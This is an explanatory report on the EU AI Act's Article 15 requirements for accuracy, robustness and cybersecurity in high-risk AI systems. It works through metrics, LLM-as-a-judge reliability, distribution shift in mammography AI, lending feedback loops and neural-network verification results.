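# Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, including multi-agent systems

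## How EU law regulates high-risk AI systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last of them in August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. *AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. Most of the Act's duties concern the next level, high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people who want a loan. For some lower-risk systems, companies only have to be open with people, for example by making clear that a chatbot is a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on most AI systems.

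Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as they are in use. Accuracy is how well a system's outputs match what is correct for its purpose, as measured by a stated metric. Robustness is resilience to unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity, in this article, is resilience to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves or what people use it for. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of the three, so a company has to look beyond Article 15 to judge whether its system is good enough.

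### A product-safety law

This approach comes from product safety law. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in the same way. Legislators write essential requirements in general terms, and the manufacturer checks that its product meets them and draws up documents to prove it. Public authorities then monitor the market and can demand the documents, test the product and order the company to withdraw it. In most cases no government agency approves the product beforehand.

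The check before sale is called the conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses the company carries it out alone, but for some, an outside testing organisation called a notified body takes part. Among the uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently call for notified bodies, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer. A company that sells CV-sorting software therefore assesses the software's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity itself, and nobody else has to review the result before employers start using the software.

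Standards are supposed to make that self-assessment less uncertain. A harmonised standard is a European standard written by a standards organisation at the Commission's request and then cited by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets one has the presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

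### Systems and models, providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. It defines a system as machine-based, operating with some autonomy, and inferring from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is a component of a system. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act regulates those models separately, according to their capabilities. Article 15 applies to the system. In a recruitment tool built on Gemini, for example, the system is the whole product, including the Gemini model, the tool's instructions to it, the connection to the employer's files and the ranking of candidates.

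A company's duties depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software firm sells the recruitment tool and a supermarket chain uses it to shortlist cashiers, the software firm is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Article 15 binds the provider. Deployers have lighter duties, though some must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment, and that the duty is due to apply from 2 December 2027.

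Under this division, the software firm is responsible for failures that may begin in a model it did not train. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this. The firm and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the suppliers will provide so that the firm can meet its obligations. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

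A deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank becomes a provider if it uses a general office assistant to score loan applicants. The original provider must then cooperate with the bank and tell it about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

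### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the first route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. The Commission's overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the examples of lifts and toys.

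The 2026 amendment tightened the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count, as long as its failure would endanger nobody. On this wording, software that stops lift doors closing on somebody is a safety component, but software that predicts when office workers will want a lift, to cut waiting times, probably is not.

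Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a third party, if it applies harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the amendment that adding a high-risk AI system does not remove this option. But the manufacturer may use it only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As long as no such documents exist for Article 15, the manufacturer cannot use this option.

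Under the second route, a system is high-risk because of its use, whatever product it is part of. Annex III lists the areas where this applies, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, and migration and border control. Within each area, it names particular uses and sometimes exceptions. For example, it covers scoring people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. A provider can argue that its system, though listed, poses no significant risk of harm. It must then document that reasoning before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database.

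Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) largely prevent providers from avoiding the high-risk obligations by leaving a use such as recruitment out of the manual. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will read the intended purpose as covering them. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service will not help if the provider's advertisements and examples promote them. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even in final form, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers of general-purpose assistants can still learn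 from them what to expect. A later section explains how the same test applies to AI agents.

After classification, a system's intended purpose also determines what its provider must measure under Article 15. An error rate that is harmless in a tool that sorts holiday photographs may be unacceptable in one that reads X-rays.

### Article 15 and the articles around it

Article 15 has five paragraphs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page they come to this:

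1. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology authorities.
3. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.
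4. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and if they go on learning after release, providers must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.
5. Systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, with measures, where appropriate, against attacks peculiar to AI such as tampering with training data.

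High-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible", while their security measures need only suit the circumstances and the risks. The second paragraph of Article 15 of the AI Act puts no duty on providers.

These requirements depend largely on five other articles. Article 9 requires a risk management system, in which the provider identifies risks and tests the system against metrics set in advance. This is the first stage at which an "appropriate" level is expressed as a figure. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically so that people can later reconstruct a failure. Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the deployer the declared accuracy and the conditions that may lower it. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting performance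 data after the sale, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. Under the amendment, however, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group provides both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's tool built on the same model. Exceptions to the AI Office's role include Annex I products and critical infrastructure.

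A provider that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The €15 million or 3% limit is the middle of three tiers in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's copy of the consolidated law. The limit is €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the amendment extended that rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million for breaching Article 15. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover per day on a company that ignores its orders.

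### The dates, and why they moved

Article 15 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The delay covers only high-risk systems. The bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models continued to apply (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026).

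In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Companies would have had to prove that they met open-ended requirements without the documents meant to explain them, and the legislators thought the cost unjustified. The complaint about standards was fair, because European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 one harmonised standard on quality management had been published and the rest were still in development.

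The Commission first proposed that the rules start a set time after the standards became available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but the rules will now start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. According to the preamble, the Commission should have guidance and standards in place in time, but the amendment contains no provision for delaying the rules if it doesn't.

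If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply to it, the Act will cover that system only once its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model was placed on the market. A company that first sells its recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell new copies in 2032 without ever having met Article 15, provided it has not significantly changed the design. One passage in the preamble is stricter, referring to a design that "remains unchanged", but the article itself sets the threshold at a significant change. The exemption may not last long for software built on models that suppliers replace several times a year. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

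### Machinery and other special cases

The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation, which governs industrial robots among other things, from Section A to Section B of Annex I. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. Only a handful of the Act's articles, not including Article 15, apply to products in Section B.

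Makers of such robots will still face similar requirements. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards specific to machinery, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The Commission has not yet adopted the new requirements, so it is unclear how closely they will follow Article 15.

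The Commission may also limit individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for AI systems in products that stayed in Section A. It may do this where a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement does, so long as overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and which requirements. A maker of medical devices preparing for 2028 may therefore not know until a year beforehand how much of Article 15 it has to meet under the AI Act and how much under medical device law.

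## Accuracy: what must be measured and declared

The accuracy a provider declares in the instructions for use under Article 15 depends on the metric it chooses, since the same system can look excellent on one metric and mediocre on another. A later section covers how accurate a system must be.

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the declared level must be one that the provider has tested and "which can be expected". The instructions must give that level, the foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups it is intended for. A bank that buys credit-scoring software should therefore learn how often the software is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often when an applicant's records are incomplete. The preamble, on the Commission's *Recital 74* page, urges providers to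 present this information clearly and without misleading statements. The preamble itself is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

The provider must also keep more detailed technical documentation for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the test logs, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. It also includes accuracy for specific groups, without the words "when appropriate", though "as applicable" qualifies the whole list. An authority may therefore see group figures that the bank never receives.

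### What counts as accuracy

The Act does not define accuracy. In machine learning the word usually means the share of all cases that a system gets right. Article 15 refers more broadly to "the relevant accuracy metrics" and lets the provider choose them.

AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, also takes the broad view. Its example of a system that separates false complaints from true ones uses the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a system's scores separate two classes (1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none). Its example of a system that ranks employees for promotion uses discounted cumulative gain, which is higher when the most suitable people are near the top of the list. Neither metric is accuracy in the narrow sense. The guide's fictional provider also counts perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as an accuracy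 metric for the complaints system. That seems too broad, because a model can predict a complaint's wording well and still misjudge whether the complaint is true.

For systems that sort cases into two classes, most metrics start from four counts. True positives (TP) are cases the system correctly flags, and false positives (FP) are cases it wrongly flags. True negatives (TN) are cases it correctly leaves alone, and false negatives (FN) are cases it misses. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), an international technical specification, defines the three commonest metrics as follows:

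- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all cases the system gets right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that it was right to flag.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag.

### A credit-scoring example

Suppose a provider tests its credit-scoring system on 2,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted. The system flags 120 of the 200 as likely to default and wrongly flags 90 people who repaid.

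| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 1,710 | 1,790 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The accuracy is (120 + 1,710) / 2,000, or 91.5%. But a system that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate, because 1,800 of the 2,000 people repaid. ISO/IEC warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. AESIA recommends comparing a system with a trivial one that always predicts the most common outcome, but not only with that one.

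The other two metrics are more informative. Recall is 120 / 200, or 60%, so the system misses 80 of the 200 people who defaulted. Precision is 120 / 210, or 57%, so 43% of the people it flags would have repaid. A lender losing money on bad loans will care most about recall. Low precision mainly hurts applicants, who may be refused a loan they could have repaid. The provider can raise recall by flagging people at a lower risk score, but the system will then usually flag more good borrowers. The declared figures therefore hold only for a particular cut-off score, which the bank needs to know.

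The figures are also estimates from a limited sample. With 200 defaulters, the usual approximation for a 95% interval around recall is 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), which gives about 53% to 67%. For smaller groups the interval is much wider. If 20 of the defaulters were under 25 and the system flagged 8 of them, recall for that group would be 40%, with an interval of roughly 20% to 60%. The provider could not tell from this whether the system works less well for young people, and would need to test on more of them.

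The interval accounts only for sampling error, and conditions may change after the test. Suppose the default rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the system still flags 60% of people who default and 5% of people who repay. Among 2,000 applicants, it would flag 60 who default and 95 who repay, so precision would drop to 39%. Accuracy would rise to about 93%, but a system that never flagged anyone would reach 95%. A change in the default rate is thus one of the foreseeable circumstances that Article 13 requires the provider to mention.

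### What an honest declaration would say

"The system is 91.5% accurate" would be true, and it does name a metric and a level. It would also give most readers a false impression, and the provider would struggle to explain in the technical documentation why that metric suited a task in which only one person in ten defaults. An honest declaration might read:

> We tested the system on 2,000 past borrowers, of whom 10% defaulted. It flagged 60% of those who defaulted (95% interval: 53% to 67%) and 5% of those who repaid. Of the people it flagged, 43% had repaid. That share will be higher where fewer borrowers default. The system's overall accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 90% for flagging nobody. The test included only 20 defaulters under 25, too few to show whether the system works equally well for them, and nobody the lender had turned down.

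The last sentence is there because a lender only learns whether people default if it lends to them, so the declared figures may not hold for the kind of applicant it used to reject.

Articles 13 and 15 do not mention intervals. AESIA reads Annex IV as requiring error margins, but Annex IV governs the documentation for authorities. A provider could therefore record the interval in that documentation and tell the bank only "60%", leaving the bank unaware that the true figure could easily be 55%.

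### Standards for different types of task

These formulas suit yes-or-no decisions. They need adapting for a system that outlines tumours on a scan, and are of little use for one that translates asylum interviews, so standards bodies are writing separate measurement standards for different types of task.

The 2022 specification already covers classification. Besides formulas, it has rules for fair testing. The test data must not overlap with the training data, and developers must not use the test data to tune the system. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system meant to distinguish native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person are in both sets, the system can recognise the voice instead of judging the accent, and its score will be too high. The same could happen in credit scoring if one borrower's repeated applications were in both sets. A full standard, ISO/IEC 4213,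 will replace the specification. ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* indicates that the standard will also cover systems that predict quantities, group similar items or recommend things. The draft was out for comment and a vote this year.

For images and video, CEN-CENELEC's draft *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (prEN 18281, 2026) defines about 40 metrics and states that none is universal. Some depend on a setting that the provider chooses. A pedestrian detector, for example, draws a box around each person it finds. The tester counts the detection as correct if this box overlaps enough with the true one, typically if the area they share is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering this overlap threshold raises the score without improving the detector, so a declared score means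 little unless the provider also states the threshold.

The draft also requires a correction when some classes are much more common than others. One option is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of cases the system gets right in each class. The credit-scoring system would score 77.5%, the average of 60% and 95%, while never flagging anyone would score 50%. That gap is far wider than the one in ordinary accuracy, where the scores are 91.5% and 90%. CEN-CENELEC cautions that all these metrics describe performance at one point in time, under defined test conditions. iTeh Standards' *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* lists March 2027 as the publication date, nine months before the rules start for Annex III systems.

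The draft for language is ISO/IEC 23282. The contents list in DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) includes speech recognition, translation, summaries, question answering and writing code. It also has chapters on test data and on systems with several components. Work over many steps raises further problems, which a later section covers. Several of the draft's metrics compare the output with a reference text. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. This works tolerably for translation, but a good summary may share few phrases with the reference, and a bad one may differ from it only by a missing "not". The draft therefore also includes protocols for human evaluation. The comment period in Finland ended on 4 November, according to the Finnish standards association SFS (2026).

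These three standards are unfinished, so they do not yet give a presumption of conformity. The same is true of prEN 18229-4, the planned general standard on accuracy, which a later section discusses.

### When models grade models

Accuracy is hardest to measure when a system produces open-ended text. Suppose a recruitment tool writes a paragraph about each candidate. Many different paragraphs would be acceptable, and a fluent one may still credit the candidate with a degree they do not have. People can check for such errors, but reading thousands of paragraphs is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have another large language model grade the text against given criteria, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

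In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). More recent work suggests that reliability depends heavily on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models ranked answers to structured questions much as human markers did. On essays, where the human markers themselves often disagreed, models could match the overall distribution of marks without distinguishing strong essays from weak ones.

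Disagreement between people also limits what we can expect of a judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and agreement was lowest on the open-ended tasks. This makes it hard to call the model unreliable or to say what the correct grade was.

*BenGER* (2026), which tested language models as graders of German legal answers, is more worrying for providers. A model's grades were on average within 0.01 points of the mean grade from human reviewers, who themselves differed by about 24 points on a typical answer. But when compared with a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed the study's test on answers written by people and failed it on answers written by language models. The result is tentative because there were few reviewers, but it matters because a provider of a generative system has to grade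 AI-written text.

Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. The two judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, but 0.53 with each other. Both were small models, already old by late 2026, so the result may not apply to the best judges. Larger models have biases too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that grade answers about images, and found that some strongly preferred a longer answer with the same meaning, and that judges tended to favour their own answers. Research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour answers from models similar to themselves. Part of this preference may be deserved, since the preferred answers are sometimes better, and researchers use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. A provider that builds its tool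 on Gemini would still do well to have a different model grade it.

A judge can estimate the overall error rate accurately while making many individual mistakes. Suppose 100 of the recruitment tool's 1,000 paragraphs contain a factual error, and the judge catches 60 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 correct paragraphs. It reports 105 errors, or 10.5%, close to the true 10%. If an update then doubles the true error rate to 20%, the same judge will catch 120 errors and wrongly flag 40 correct paragraphs, and so report only 16%. The declared accuracy would then be too high, even though the judge seemed well calibrated when the provider first checked it.

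The provider can correct for this by having people grade a sample of the tool's own output. The sample shows how often the judge catches real errors (here 60%) and how often it raises false alarms (here 5%). The true error rate is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (16% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 20%. The human graders have to know the subject. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for instance, calls for validation against physicians before anyone uses automated judges to compare medical models at scale.

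Providers can also ask narrower questions that have a single answer, such as "Does every qualification in the summary appear in the CV?" rather than "Is this a good summary of the candidate?" They can then use precision and recall again, and declare figures that an employer could check.

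## Robustness: resilience to errors, faults and feedback loops

The accuracy a provider declares holds only under the conditions of its test. The robustness duty concerns what happens when those conditions change or something goes wrong for reasons other than a deliberate attack.

### What Article 15(4) requires

Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system and in its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act does not define these three terms. In software that flags mammograms (breast X-rays) that need a closer look, a fault inside the system could be a rounding error that appears when the hospital moves the software to cheaper chips. In the environment, a patient could move and blur the image, a radiographer could label a left breast as a right one, or an update to the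 patient database could change the date format, so that the software misreads patients' ages.

Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reconcile the two phrases by reading "appropriate" as "as resilient as possible" for robustness. This standard is not absolute, because the Act also takes account of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some residual risk. A provider need not remove every fault, but it would struggle to justify leaving out an inexpensive and well-known safeguard.

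Providers must take both technical and organisational measures. Article 15(4) suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, but does not require it. A backup, such as a second server running the same software, takes over when a component fails. A fail-safe plan puts the system into a safe state, for instance by sending all mammograms to two radiologists. Duplication protects against broken hardware but not against the model's own mistakes, because two copies of a model will misread the same images. The same problem arises when AI agents check each other.

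A fail-safe plan also has to start at the right moment. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing robustness, allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to a person. The assessment can then focus on how well the system detects inputs that require a handover. If the mammogram software is unreliable on 200 of 10,000 images and detects 150 of them, it will process the other 50 without alerting anybody.

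### A hospital's new X-ray machine

A system's performance can decline without any fault because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data it receives in use and the data it learned from. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images may look better to a radiologist, but their contrast, noise and processing differ from those in the training data.

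It is debatable whether a new machine counts as an error, fault or inconsistency. The Act's preamble, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), supports a broad reading because it covers undesirable behaviour that results from "limitations within the systems or the environment".

Suppose the software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and flags scores above 60. On the old machine, scores average 40 for healthy women and 65 for women with cancer, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the software flags 66 of the women with cancer and 473 healthy women. The new machine lowers every score by 5 points, so the software now flags 50 of the women with cancer and 184 healthy women.

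Staff would see far fewer false alarms and might conclude that the software had improved, since missed cancers may take months or years to be discovered. In this simple case, the provider could correct the problem by lowering the cut-off to 55.

Real shifts in input data, such as a change of mammography device, can affect an AI system's performance. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one algorithm on images from three devices. Setting a separate cut-off for each device reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the algorithm working alone still did worse than the existing system of two human readers and a consensus conference. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, models trained to predict breast density from one manufacturer's images did significantly worse on other manufacturers'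 images. A model trained on images from a mixture of manufacturers generalised best.

Images carry traces of where they came from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers trained a network to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray belonged to. The network was right almost every time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can learn to rely on such traces instead of signs of disease.

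A shift may occur without a new machine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found that image-processing versions and settings varied between systems and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI, but it suggests that a routine software update could cause a shift that hospital staff would not think to report.

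Accuracy can also fall when the proportions of familiar inputs change. ISO/IEC's draft describes a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women and then used where 80% of speakers are men. If it is 85% accurate for men and 95% for women, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, even though it processes each voice exactly as before.

### A feedback loop in lending

Providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a credit-scoring system might retrain every month on the lender's own repayment records and refuse applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 12%. In this example, people who have recently moved to the country default 10% of the time, like everybody else.

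1. The lender makes its first 50 loans to newcomers, and 7 of them default. That is 14%. Chance alone would produce 7 or more defaults about 23% of the time.
2. The system retrains, estimates newcomers' risk at 14% and starts to refuse them.
3. The lender makes no more loans to newcomers, so it gains no more repayment records from them.
4. At the next retraining, the system has only the same 50 loans to learn from. The estimate stays at 14%, and the refusals continue.

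If only 3 of the 50 had defaulted, the estimate of 6% would also have been wrong, but the lender would have kept lending and used the new records to correct it. Only mistakes that count against newcomers therefore persist.

The lender can break the loop by accepting some refused applicants at random. If 200 such loans produce 20 defaults, the total is 27 defaults out of 250 loans, or 10.8%, and the system will accept newcomers again.

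For systems that keep learning, ISO/IEC's draft requires the provider to assess the network on both the new data and the earlier data after an update. This would reveal whether a system had become worse at something it used to do well, but not the lender's problem, because neither dataset includes the newcomers the lender refused.

Systems that have stopped learning can also change the data they receive. If applicants discover that a scoring system rewards people for closing unused credit cards, many will close them, and the number of cards will no longer distinguish careful borrowers from careless ones. The feedback provision does not cover such systems, but Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may still have to address these loops under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy. This is persuasive because Article 15(1) does not distinguish between systems that keep learning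 and those that do not.

### Local robustness

Much technical research concerns a narrower property, local robustness. Let f be a classifier and x an input that it classifies correctly. Then f is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words, no change of size ε or less alters the answer. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. With 256 brightness levels and ε = 2/255, each value may rise or fall by up to two levels, which a person would hardly notice. Nobody could test every possible change, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take five levels, there are 5^3072 variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

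Local robustness has several limits. ISO/IEC (2022), a draft of the standard on formal methods, points out that a guarantee for one test image does not extend to others. A program that calls every mammogram healthy is perfectly robust in this sense but useless. A new X-ray machine may change most pixels by far more than ε, which the guarantee does not cover. A system also should not ignore every small change, since a few bright specks can indicate cancer. The draft therefore distinguishes stability, which is desirable when a change is only noise, from sensitivity, which is desirable when the change carries information.

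So the claim that a system is robust means little by itself. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that providers have to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. For example, the mammogram provider might claim that the software will still find at least 60% of cancers on any of five named machines, which a hospital could check.

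### Proof, sampling and trials

ISO/IEC (2021), the overview that opens the ISO/IEC 24029 series, divides methods for assessing robustness into formal, statistical and empirical. The series covers only neural networks, so it does not apply to a credit-scoring system built on decision trees. Complying with the series does not give a presumption of conformity. The planned European standard on robustness, prEN 18229-5, is covered later, in the discussion of what level of robustness is appropriate.

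**Formal methods** aim to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. A common technique calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and adds them to get z. Since z equals 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that tracks only ranges calculates −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, which gives −4 to 4 for z.

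The wider range is safe but imprecise. If the network's answer changed only when z exceeded 3, the answer would be stable, but the tool could not prove it. More precise tools track how each value depends on the inputs and split difficult cases into smaller ones until they find a proof or a counterexample. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Statistical methods test a random sample of perturbations. Suppose a provider tests 3,000 and the system fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

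The bound applies only to perturbations drawn in the same way as those tested. A test with random noise provides no evidence about rotated images, and a test on 3,000 variants of one mammogram provides evidence only about that mammogram. Even a failure rate of 0.1% allows a vast number of failures among the 5^3,072 variants of a small image, and an attacker could search for them deliberately.

Another statistical approach is to compare performance under normal and difficult conditions, but the result depends on the metric. In the earlier credit-scoring example, the system flagged 120 of 200 defaulters and was 91.5% accurate. If incomplete records cut the number of defaulters flagged to 80 and changed nothing else, recall would fall from 60% to 40%, but accuracy only to 89.5%. A provider that reported only the drop in accuracy could call the system robust, although it now missed 120 defaulters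 instead of 80. ISO/IEC's statistical draft requires the provider to set and justify the largest acceptable drop in advance, but does not prescribe a figure.

**Empirical methods** include field trials, retrospective testing and benchmarks. Trials can uncover problems that nobody thought to simulate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, and found a distribution shift that required them to recalibrate the cut-off. A provider that had stopped after the first phase would have released the system with the wrong cut-off, despite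 the very large sample.

### How far formal proof scales

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. One of this year's benchmarks, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), used networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool can prove local robustness.

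| Images and network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The images in CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are far smaller than a mammogram. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255, the wider network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. The tool's time limit may explain this whole difference, so the lower figure does not show that the wider network is less robust. If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach a certified accuracy of 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

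The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not rule out verification. But some properties in that benchmark allow only one pixel to change. Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, are harder to verify. The team that proposed them for the competition cut them to two or three layers, which left them only about 60% accurate on ordinary images.

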